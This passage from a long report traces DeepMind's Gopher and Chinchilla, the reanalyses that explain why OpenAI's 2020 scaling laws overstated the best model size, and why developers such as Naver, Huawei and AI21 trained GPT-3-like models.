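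DeepMind compared Gopher with other large language models on the 124 tasks for which those models had published results. The models included GPT-3, Jurassic-1 from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia. Gopher did better than the best of them on 100 tasks. The table gives some scores in percent. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and guessing would score 25.

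| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Paid online raters | Experts or careful readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school reading | 46.8 | 71.6 | 69.4 | 94.2 |
| Middle-school reading | 58.1 | 75.1 | 85.1 | 95.4 |
| MMLU | 43.9 | 60.0 | 34.5 | 89.8 |

Size cannot explain all of this. Megatron-Turing NLG was nearly twice as large as Gopher but scored only 47.9 on the high-school reading test, so DeepMind's choice of training text probably mattered a good deal. But the text alone was not enough, since a 7.1-billion-parameter version of Gopher trained on the same collection scored 30.6.

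The smaller versions also let DeepMind measure what scale added. Gopher beat the best smaller version by more than 25 percent on 79 of 152 tasks, and did the same or worse on 16. On one test of recognizing figures of speech, accuracy rose from 16.8 to 52.7 percent. Scale helped least in mathematics, logic and common sense, and Gopher did worse than a smaller version on high-school mathematics. In fact-checking, larger models got better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling false claims from those the evidence didn't settle.

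Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. They also called the large Transformer "likely a transitory stage" on the way to more efficient designs. Later models became very good at mathematics, partly through new training methods. Jack Rae, who led the Gopher work and later Google's work on reasoning, credits much of this to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But a manager who read the Gopher paper in late 2021 would have found strong evidence that larger models know more and only weak evidence that they reason better.

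Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind held the Gopher paper back for about nine months, partly to delay wide access to such a powerful model. In the meantime, outsiders underestimated what was possible. In September 2021, forecasters competing for prizes expected the best MMLU score to be about 57 percent in June 2022 and 63 percent a year later. Nine months before they made those forecasts, DeepMind had finished training a model that could score 60 percent.

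### Games, neuroscience and proteins

Little in DeepMind's earlier work suggested that it would build a giant text predictor. Its co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had designed video games and then studied the brain. His doctoral research found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also had trouble imagining new experiences. Hassabis concluded from this that general intelligence needs an internal model of the world in which to try out possible futures, according to a summary of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him (tianpan.co, 2026). DeepMind's programs learned Atari games and Go by reinforcement learning. In November 2020, while Gopher was training, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 proteins in an international contest to predict protein shapes.

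Hassabis and his colleagues also seem to have thought little of OpenAI's methods. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, quotes Mallaby as writing that they disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer adds that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. But remarks about a rival are weak evidence of how a laboratory will use its chips, and DeepMind had never objected to large amounts of computation in themselves. In 2017 it had used about half as much compute on a Go program as OpenAI later used to train GPT-3.

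In 2020 Gwern argued that this outlook would keep DeepMind from following OpenAI. He took Hassabis to hold the weak scaling hypothesis, and thought that building general AI one module at a time would take DeepMind another decade or two. His example was Agent57, an Atari-playing program that combined many separate techniques. He thought DeepMind would not "bet the company" on anything, and was relaxed about competition because it had so much talent and private code and because Google's money would not run out. He expected laboratories like DeepMind and Google Brain to be too set in their ways to try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late.

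### Geoffrey Irving's account

Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He later told Ben Cottier that people who worked on Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived. They wanted the models for alignment research, which studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. He added that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

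If Irving's memory is right, the project very probably began before the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, and perhaps before the scaling-laws paper of January. It also had a purpose that did not depend on either paper, which was to provide the capable language models that three alignment methods need. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. This is meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do, but it only works if the systems can follow and produce a serious argument. The related methods, amplification and recursive reward modelling, use AI systems to break a hard question or a hard evaluation into parts that a person can check.

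Other evidence supports this account of the motive. Rae and colleagues call the use of language models for safe AI "a central motivation" of their work. The announcement by Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021), *Language modelling at scale*, also mentions all three methods. A company has reasons to claim such a motive after building an expensive model, but DeepMind did go on to use its models for safety research. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving discusses three such projects with the podcaster Daniel Filan, including one that trained a language model to back up its claims with citations.

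Irving's account may also reflect OpenAI's influence. He had led a research team there, according to LawZero's short biography *Geoffrey Irving*, and he was there when OpenAI announced GPT-2. He, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, and Amodei also co-authored the amplification proposal that the Gopher paper cites. Anthropic's founders say they enlarged OpenAI's models for much the same reason, because the existing ones were too weak for alignment research. Irving may have brought both the plan and the reason for it to DeepMind, in which case the people who built GPT-3 influenced the project even though it was independent of GPT-3 itself.

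However, Irving's phrase "soon after I joined" describes only the timing, and he did not say that he had persuaded anyone. DeepMind researchers had proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018, so the laboratory had its own reason to want better language models. The paper lists Irving as one of six people who designed the model and its training. Rae, listed first, was already at DeepMind, where he had worked on neural networks with large external memories, according to an AI Engineer profile. Without Irving, DeepMind would still have had people who could build Gopher, but it might have had nobody senior who wanted it so early.

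GPT-3's influence is easier to see in Gopher's training run than in the start of the project. DeepMind copied the Wikipedia text in October 2020 and collected the web pages and computer code in November, well after the GPT-3 paper. Gopher follows GPT-2's design with two modifications. Like GPT-3, it was trained on 300 billion tokens and had a context window of 2,048 tokens. DeepMind used more compute than OpenAI had, and put all the extra into a larger model rather than more text. That was consistent with OpenAI's 2020 advice, which DeepMind corrected in 2022 with Chinchilla. DeepMind may have made some of these choices only to make comparison with GPT-3 easy, but together they suggest that by late 2020 it was using OpenAI's model as its reference point. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, saw it that way too, and used the headline "DeepMind builds a GPT-3 model" in his newsletter, Import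 AI (2021).

Irving's remark does not specify how large a model the group had in mind before May 2020. Researchers who wanted to test debate might have been content with 10 or 20 billion parameters for a year or two. An "organizational push" probably means that it became easier to get thousands of chips and dozens of engineers for one model. Rethink Priorities holds that DeepMind, like Google, had the means to build a model like GPT-3 but did not realize how useful it would be. Irving's account suggests that some people at DeepMind had already realized this, at least in part, and that GPT-3 helped to convince the people who allocated resources. Cottier used Irving's remark in estimating how many months GPT-3 saved DeepMind.

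### What other authors remember

In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*, Rae said he had been working on pretraining "let's say 6 years ago", when training a model with 100 billion parameters or more was at "an alchemy stage" and countless things could go wrong. Taken literally, this would mean that DeepMind was attempting models of nearly GPT-3's size in 2019. But he was making a point about difficulty and gave a round number, and Gopher was only four and a half years old at the time of the interview. His remark is consistent with Irving's timing but doesn't confirm it.

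In the same interview, Rae explained why several companies had released similar reasoning models within a few months of each other. He said that people notice "even very small bits of information" about where a model is improving, and that researchers then flood into the area. He was talking about 2024 and 2025, when far more people worked on such models. But if researchers reacted similarly in 2020, a published result as large as GPT-3 would have been more than enough to redirect a group already working on language models.

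The Gopher paper credits GPT-3 with realizing in practice the gains that scaling laws had predicted. Demis Hassabis, a co-author and the head of DeepMind, later said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Demis Hassabis* that how far scaling had gone was "pretty surprising to almost everyone", including those who first worked on the hypothesis, and called large models "almost unreasonably effective for what they are". Given both accounts, DeepMind probably had no settled plan in early 2020 to build a model as large as GPT-3 independently of OpenAI.

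### How well Gwern's forecast held up

Gwern was wrong about what DeepMind would do after GPT-3. Within about six months of the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind was training Gopher, a dense model 60 percent larger than GPT-3. By 2022, Gwern had acknowledged that both DeepMind and Google Brain had "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020, and that DeepMind had done so fairly quickly, given when it apparently started Gopher.

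He was closer to the truth about the stakes. If GPT-3's final training run cost the estimated $12 million, Gopher's, which took twice as much computation, would have cost about $24 million. According to tianpan.co, DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 on revenue of £266 million, so its costs that year were about £740 million, or roughly $1 billion. Gopher's final run would have been 2 to 3 percent of that. OpenAI spent about another three times as much on preparatory work as on the final run, and if DeepMind did the same, Gopher would have taken about a tenth of a year's costs. The comparison is rough because DeepMind did not pay OpenAI's prices, but it is hard to say that DeepMind staked the company on Gopher. By contrast, OpenAI gave GPT-3 more than half of its computing power, according to Kantrowitz.

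His description of DeepMind's beliefs also fits much of what it published with Gopher. In the announcement, DeepMind placed language models within "a broader portfolio of AI research". It also introduced RETRO, a language model that looks up relevant passages in a large store of text while it works. DeepMind said the design was inspired by the brain's "dedicated memory mechanisms", and reported that RETRO performed about as well as an ordinary Transformer with ten times as many parameters. This is roughly what one would expect from a laboratory that held the weak scaling hypothesis.

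So DeepMind could build a model larger than GPT-3 without committing to scale as OpenAI did. Its next major language model, Chinchilla, used no more compute than Gopher. According to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, which draws on Mallaby's book, the company as a whole turned to language models only after ChatGPT, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanded that it build its own as a "code red" mission. That model became Gemini.

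## Chinchilla's correction of the 2020 scaling laws

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but made the model a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, which showed that OpenAI's 2020 advice to put most of any extra compute into a larger model gave too much weight to model size. By then, several companies had trained models on too little text for their size. If the originators get credit for making others commit to scale, they also bear some responsibility for the money others spent on these oversized models.

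### The habit of 300 billion tokens

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the correction in March 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They started from the problem that a developer has to choose the size of a very large model and the amount of text before training starts, because it can train the model only once. The developer usually knows how many chips it will have and for how long.

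OpenAI's formulas implied that developers should add only a little more text as compute grew, and most did not add even that. The table uses the figures that Hoffmann and colleagues collected.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
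| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG with about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, they should have used about 30 percent more text, but they used 10 percent less. Developers seem to have copied GPT-3 at least as much as they followed those laws.

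### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways.

The first method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" was to train models of each size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the paper identified the run with the lowest loss and noted the model's size and how much text it had seen. It then fitted power laws to these results.

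For the second method, the team fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, giving the smaller models more text. At each budget, loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models can't learn enough and the largest have seen too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss, then traced how that size changed as the budget grew.

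The third method was to fit one formula to all the final losses:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Because compute is about 6 × N × D, the formula implies that the best N grows as compute to the power β / (α + β) and the best D as compute to the power α / (α + β). If the two penalties shrink equally fast, both powers are one half.

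| Source | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Growth of the best model with 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, best run at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 32 times |
| DeepMind, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 30 times |
| DeepMind, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 24 times |
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 155 times |

DeepMind repeated the fixed-budget method on a different collection of web pages and on computer code, with similar results. If parameters and text grow equally, the number of tokens per parameter stays constant, and on DeepMind's data it was about 20. This gives a simple rule for any budget C:

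C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

For GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the best model size is the square root of 3.14 × 10²³ / 120, or about 51 billion parameters, and the best amount of training text is about one trillion tokens. GPT-3 had 3.4 times as many parameters and less than a third of the text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate in one place that a model of GPT-3's size would have needed 3.7 trillion tokens, and in another 4.2 trillion. Training on that much text would have taken 12 to 14 times as much compute as OpenAI used.

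### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods gave a best model size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. DeepMind built Chinchilla at the top of this range, with as many layers as Gopher but half the width. DeepMind already had enough text for the longer training run, because Gopher had used only a small part of it. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of two other models where available.

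| Test | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 43.9 | – | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| High-school reading | 46.8 | 47.9 | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 tasks | – | – | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 29.9 | – | 28.2 | 35.5 |

Chinchilla's MMLU score was higher than forecasters had expected for June 2023, and it reached that score more than a year before then. It did worse than Gopher on only 4 of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, and on 4 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks.

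The comparison is imperfect. DeepMind also slightly changed the mix of text and used a new optimizer (the procedure that turns calculated errors into parameter updates), which it found improved results by itself. A model trained on four times as much text is also more likely to have seen the test questions, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of plain text prediction. These differences may account for part of Chinchilla's lead, but hardly for a gain of 8 to 11 points on such varied tests.

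The extrapolation to larger compute budgets is less certain. DeepMind had only two comparable runs at this scale, and its data showed a slight curve where a power law should give a straight line. If the curve is real, the best model size for very large budgets is even smaller than DeepMind estimated.

Chinchilla had fewer parameters than Gopher, so it also cost about a quarter as much to run. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, so the excess parameters raised the company's costs every time a customer used the model.

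### Why OpenAI had reached a different answer

OpenAI and DeepMind had measured nearly the same thing, but researchers didn't work out why their results differed until 2024. The counterfactual depends partly on whether OpenAI's mistake was unusual or one that most teams would have made in 2020.

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, which lets the model settle and improves the loss. OpenAI had lowered it on the same schedule for every model, spread over about 130 billion tokens, and had then used losses from partway through. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was worse than it would have been on a shorter schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this had made short runs look less effective than they were.

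This explanation was plausible, but DeepMind had shown only that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the best split. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested it directly in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters in more than 900 runs, starting from an imitation of OpenAI's settings and correcting one thing at a time. Matching the schedule to each run changed the exponent for parameters only slightly. At the budgets they studied, the best model never needed more than 10 billion tokens, and by then OpenAI's schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent, so the mismatch had affected all the runs about equally.

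The way OpenAI counted parameters mattered more. Kaplan and colleagues left out the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers (the embedding parameters) because their curves were more consistent without it. The table is less than half a percent of GPT-3, but it is about half of a network with 8 layers and a width of 512, which has 25 million parameters without the table and 51 million with it. A network with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 has 302 million without it and 353 million with it. From the first network to the second, the full count grows sevenfold, while the count without the table grows twelvefold. Omitting the table when studying small models therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does.

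Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the disagreement to OpenAI's way of counting parameters and its use of small models. When they simulated DeepMind's study under those conditions, they got exponents close to OpenAI's.

Porian and colleagues found that OpenAI had also left out the computation in the network's last layer, which converts the network's result into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. In their experiments, this omission made the compute estimate about 10 percent too low for the larger models and about 90 percent too low for the smallest.

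Two training settings caused most of the remaining discrepancy. Developers usually start with a very low learning rate and raise it over a warmup period. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. The best amount of text for a very small model was less than that, so the model had to train too long just to finish the warmup. This inflated the estimate of the best amount of text at small budgets, which made that amount seem to grow slowly as budgets increased. OpenAI also used about half a million tokens in every step, which left small models with only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this problem and corrected for it with a formula, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian and colleagues instead searched for good settings for each model size.

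The table shows how the exponent changed on two collections of web text. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row replaces the matched schedule with a constant learning rate after warmup.

| Change to the experiment | Text from pages linked on Reddit | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of OpenAI's settings | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
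| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the other settings for each size, with no schedule | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The exponents in the last row almost match DeepMind's, even without correcting the learning-rate schedule, which DeepMind had suspected of causing the discrepancy. The faults that mattered all affected small models most, which changed the slope of the fitted line. OpenAI then extended that line to a model more than a hundred times larger than any it had measured.

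### Whether it was a bug

In July 2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimizing large models at OpenAI, revived the argument about the learning rate in a blog post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, which said the original law was wrong because of a bug. The Chinese outlet 新智元 summarized his argument in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, whose title refers to OpenAI's collapse and a colossal waste of computing power. By its account, Almeida blames the fixed limit of about 130 billion tokens combined with a learning rate that fell to zero at the end. The curves flattened because the model could no longer change much, which made it seem that more text would not help. OpenAI had said its results hardly depended on the schedule. He argues that this was true under that limit, but not when a developer can keep adding text.

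Almeida had inside knowledge of the work, but the experiments by Porian and colleagues are better evidence about the cause than his recollection. The experiments reproduced DeepMind's result with a learning rate that never decayed, at least for models with fewer than a billion parameters. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a critical reply to the Chinese coverage, points out that these findings conflict with Almeida's account. It also reports that he admits he missed the problem himself and wants only a corrective note on the 2020 paper. 新智元 adds that he had thought the schedule looked too carefully chosen to question. Several people at OpenAI reportedly vaguely sensed a problem, but none of them found the cause.

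Other explanations still circulate. According to 新智元, Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI researcher, treats how parameters were counted as the mainstream explanation in her 2026 review, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* instead attributes the problem to OpenAI's use of models that had not finished training. Unfinished training cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and DeepMind agreed that the best use of compute is to stop training well before a model has learned all it can.

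Another team running the study under 2020's conditions could have made a different mistake from OpenAI's, or a smaller one, so *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* goes too far in concluding that any team would have drawn the same biased curve. Small models were the obvious thing to measure in 2020 because they needed little compute, but OpenAI chose to use a long warmup and a fixed number of tokens per step. Baidu researchers had found in 2017 that the size of the best network for predicting words grew as the amount of data to the power 0.69. If compute is proportional to size times data, the best size grows as compute to the power 0.41, which is closer to DeepMind's 0.50 than OpenAI's 0.73 is. Baidu used recurrent networks and was not looking for the best use of a fixed budget, so the match may be partly luck.

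### Checks on DeepMind's result

DeepMind's paper also had an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and examined the paper's third method. DeepMind had reported a suspiciously narrow range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. According to 新智元, the fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the resulting value was so small that the program stopped too early. The DeepMind researchers acknowledged the mistake. The corrected exponent is 0.51, in line with the other two methods.

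At Gopher's compute budget, the faulty formula gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, or about 60 tokens per parameter instead of 20. The error had little effect on DeepMind because it had two other estimates to compare and built the larger model. Kaplan and colleagues had also estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in two ways, by measuring it directly and by deriving it from one of their fitted formulas. The two exponents agreed, at 0.73 and about 0.71, but both were based on the same kind of small training runs, so comparing them did not expose the mistake.

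Schaeffer and colleagues found another inconsistency in 2025. The parameter counts that DeepMind published for its 50 models differ by up to 15.2 percent from those calculated with the standard formula, but the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter with either count. The team then deliberately distorted the counts to test the result. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the ratio but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made the ratio change as budgets grew. That distortion resembles OpenAI's omission of the embedding table, which also affects small models much more than large ones.

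Disagreements like these are common. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that the formula, the training settings and the fitting method can all change a study's conclusions.

Even a correct ratio of tokens to parameters only minimizes the loss for a given training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model that costs less to run. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. When text is scarce, the best choice shifts towards larger models. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, studied repeated training on a fixed collection of text. For 5 trillion tokens, DeepMind's ratio gives 250 billion parameters however much compute is available, but they found that the best size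 keeps growing with compute. By their extrapolation, it reaches about 7,000 times DeepMind's figure at 10²⁹ FLOP, counting all the models in a group that work together. These findings don't vindicate OpenAI's 2020 estimate, which was supposed to apply when text is plentiful.

### What the wrong split cost

The corrected third method makes it possible to estimate how much compute the oversized models wasted. With the values that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained, the formula is

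loss ≈ 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

For GPT-3, the penalty for limited size is about 0.06 and the penalty for limited training is about 0.13, so more training would have helped more than a larger network. A model with 40 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens has the same total penalty, 0.19, but takes only 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The table repeats the calculation for three other models, using 20 tokens per parameter each time. The results are rough because DeepMind fitted the formula to much smaller models trained on its own text.

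| Model | Compute used (FLOP) | Smaller model with the same predicted loss | Compute it would need (FLOP) | Share of the compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15E+23 | 40 billion parameters, 0.8 trillion tokens | 1.9E+23 | 61% |
| Gopher | 5.0E+23 | 46 billion parameters, 0.9 trillion tokens | 2.5E+23 | 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6E+23 | 49 billion parameters, 1.0 trillion tokens | 2.9E+23 | 34% |
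| PaLM | 2.5E+24 | 110 billion parameters, 2.2 trillion tokens | 1.5E+24 | 58% |

By this estimate, nearly half of the compute used for these four models was unnecessary. At the compute price implied by the estimated $12 million cost of GPT-3's final run, the excess for all four would have cost only about $75 million. The field trained other oversized models, but the total was far below the trillion dollars of wasted compute that some Chinese headlines suggested in 2026.

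Porian and colleagues say that OpenAI's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. But the law's originators were only partly responsible for these models being too large. Other companies chose to keep training text at about 300 billion tokens even when the formula gave a higher figure, and a record number of parameters made good publicity. DeepMind had the chips and staff to check the ratio of parameters to tokens before it trained Gopher.

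Developers might not have done better without OpenAI's advice, because the models they built in 2019 were usually too small for the compute used to train them. By DeepMind's ratio, Facebook should have used RoBERTa-Large's compute to train a model with about 6 billion parameters, 17 times as many as RoBERTa-Large had. The ratio applies only loosely to RoBERTa, which Facebook trained on the same text repeatedly to fill in missing words. But Google's Meena, which did predict the next token, was also more than ten times too small. GPT-3 was 3.4 times too large. Kaplan and colleagues were right to tell developers to build much larger models and stop training them earlier, but they recommended too large a change.

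The mistake may have slowed OpenAI's followers in one way and sped them up in another. It made scaling look like a harder engineering problem, because a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is much harder to split across chips than one with 51 billion. A small company that read the correct law in 2020 might have thought a competitive model was within reach. But it would also have needed a trillion tokens of good text, and the filtered web pages that were OpenAI's largest source for GPT-3 had only about 410 billion. Because Kaplan and colleagues underestimated the need for text, OpenAI and its imitators could start with the text they had.

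### DeepMind as a second discoverer

DeepMind's study is the best evidence that someone other than OpenAI could have measured the law. DeepMind used more and larger models than OpenAI had, and its fixed-budget method did not rely on OpenAI's fitted formulas. It also had an independent reason to do the work, since any laboratory about to pay for an enormous training run wants to know the best model size in advance.

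Chinchilla's correction built on OpenAI's work. Hoffmann and colleagues credit Kaplan and colleagues with first showing a predictable relationship between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude. They also adopted the question of how to divide a fixed compute budget, the assumption that the answer follows a power law, and the rule that compute is about 6 × N × D. OpenAI's published exponents gave them a specific claim to test. They could have started without OpenAI's paper, since the formula in their third method has the same form as one published at MIT in 2019. But they would have had to decide by themselves that the question was worth more than 400 training runs.

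The decisive test also depended on earlier spending. Hoffmann and colleagues could show that a smaller model was better only because DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a project that GPT-3 had helped win support for. A laboratory that measured the scaling law before anyone had built a very large model would have had the curves but no large model to outperform, and it would still have had to persuade someone to pay for the first large run.

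## How other companies and countries came to train very large models

Nvidia and Microsoft had found reasons to pay for large language models before GPT-3 existed. Most of the other developers who built one in 2021 and 2022 were responding to GPT-3, and many of them said so. But a big company could train one model for a few million dollars and leave the rest of its plans unchanged. Spending became very large only after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nearly two years after the originators left.

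### Nvidia and Microsoft before GPT-3

Nvidia's engineers were working on how to train models too large for a single GPU's memory, which at the time meant models with more than about 1.3 billion parameters. Google's Mesh-TensorFlow could split such models across chips, but it relied on a special compiler, and researchers had to rewrite their models to use it. In September 2019, *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues) described a method that needed only a few additions to an ordinary Transformer program.

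Part of each Transformer layer multiplies its input by a large table of parameters, applies a simple function to every number in the result, and multiplies that by a second table. Nvidia gave each GPU some columns of the first table and the matching rows of the second. Each GPU could then do both multiplications without waiting for the others, and the GPUs had to add up their results only once, at the end. The attention part of the layer is just as easy to divide, because different GPUs can make its many separate comparisons. Nvidia split each copy of its largest model across eight GPUs and ran 64 copies side by side. The 512 GPUs were 76 percent as efficient as a single GPU working alone.

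Judging from its training settings, the resulting 8.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 157 billion tokens with 7.8E+21 FLOP, a fortieth of the compute used for GPT-3. Shoeybi and colleagues wrote that larger language models were "dramatically more useful", but they presented their work mainly as a tool for others and published the code.

Microsoft announced its 17-billion-parameter model on 10 February 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* says the company was following the trend that larger models give better results. The company had noticed that a larger model needed fewer examples to learn each new task, and examples are expensive to collect. It therefore thought that training one central model and sharing it across many uses, such as writing assistance in Office, was more efficient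 than training a new model for every task. Brown and colleagues made a similar case for GPT-3 three months later.

Microsoft used Nvidia's code and the same type of training text, and trained for the same number of steps as Nvidia, so training its model took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-3's total. Microsoft also added its own software, DeepSpeed, which let it train with 256 GPUs instead of the 1,024 that Nvidia's code alone would have needed.

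These two projects owed little to the scaling laws paper, since Nvidia's came before it and Microsoft announced its model less than three weeks after it. Both were still connected to OpenAI, because Nvidia had enlarged OpenAI's GPT-2 and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019. If OpenAI had existed without Anthropic's founders, Nvidia and Microsoft would probably have built the same models.

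It is much less clear that they would have gone on to build a model like GPT-3. Their next large model, the joint Megatron-Turing NLG of October 2021, took more than 50 times as much compute as Turing-NLG. By then GPT-3 had shown what such a model could do, and Cottier doubts that the two companies would have spent so much if GPT-3 had disappointed.

### What moved the developers who came later

The table lists the main developers outside OpenAI, Google and DeepMind that set out to build something like GPT-3, apart from Nvidia and Microsoft.

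| Developer | Model | Date | Parameters | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and partners, China | PanGu-α | April 2021 | 207 billion | GPT-3 was mainly English, and OpenAI restricted access to it |
| Naver, South Korea | HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | 204 billion | A Korean model and "AI sovereignty" |
| AI21 Labs, Israel | Jurassic-1 | August 2021 | 178 billion | Selling language models to developers outside the big laboratories |
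| EleutherAI, an online group of volunteers | GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | A public copy of GPT-3 |
| Meta, formerly Facebook | OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | Letting researchers study a model like GPT-3 |
| BigScience, an international research project | BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | Opening such models to more researchers and languages |

For Naver and Huawei, GPT-3's shortcoming was its focus on English, which made up about 93 percent of its training text. Korean made up less than 0.02 percent. In *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) described an 82-billion-parameter version of Naver's HyperCLOVA as a Korean variant of GPT-3. They tested eight model sizes and found that the scaling law also held in Korean. On one reading test, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 9 percent for the smallest model to 69 percent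 for the largest.

Naver began to invest heavily in very large models in the autumn of 2020, according to a description on Futurium, a European Commission website. This was soon after the first demonstrations of GPT-3 spread online, so Naver may have been responding to GPT-3, though the timing does not prove it. Naver pointed out that its model had more parameters than OpenAI's and said it gave Korea "AI sovereignty" against models that mostly work in English or Chinese.

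In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) called GPT-3 "revolutionary" because users no longer had to retrain a model for each task. They trained their own model on 2,048 of Huawei's AI chips with Huawei's software, which showed that a company could do this without Nvidia. The model had about 200 billion parameters but was trained on little data for its size. Cottier puts the compute at about 5E+22 FLOP, enough for only about 40 billion tokens, or a fifth of a token per parameter. Zeng and colleagues reported scores on standard tasks only for versions with up to 13 billion parameters.

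In VentureBeat's *Naver trained a GPT-3-like Korean language model*, Jack Clark said that "different nations care a lot about how their own culture is represented". But a government or national champion worries about relying on a foreign model only once one exists, so without GPT-3 the Korean and Chinese projects might have waited for whichever American model came next.

AI21 Labs, which complained that big technology companies produced almost all language models, wanted a product and offered Jurassic-1 to any developer who signed up. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) said in *Jurassic-1* that the model was "inspired by OpenAI's pioneering work on GPT-3". They copied GPT-3's learning rate, batch size and 300 billion training tokens, and tried to partly reproduce its mix of text. But they used 76 wider layers instead of 96, and a vocabulary five times as large, which let the model represent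 the same text with 28 percent fewer tokens. Both models averaged 66.7 percent across ten tasks when given no examples.

A training run on more than 800 GPUs was a huge investment for AI21, which had raised about $34.5 million before this. It staked a larger share of its resources than Naver, which had about $13 billion in assets. Yet Lieber and colleagues wrote that radical advances would take more than larger networks and more data, adding, "But size does matter." A start-up could invest in a large model because customers might pay for it, without believing the strong scaling hypothesis.

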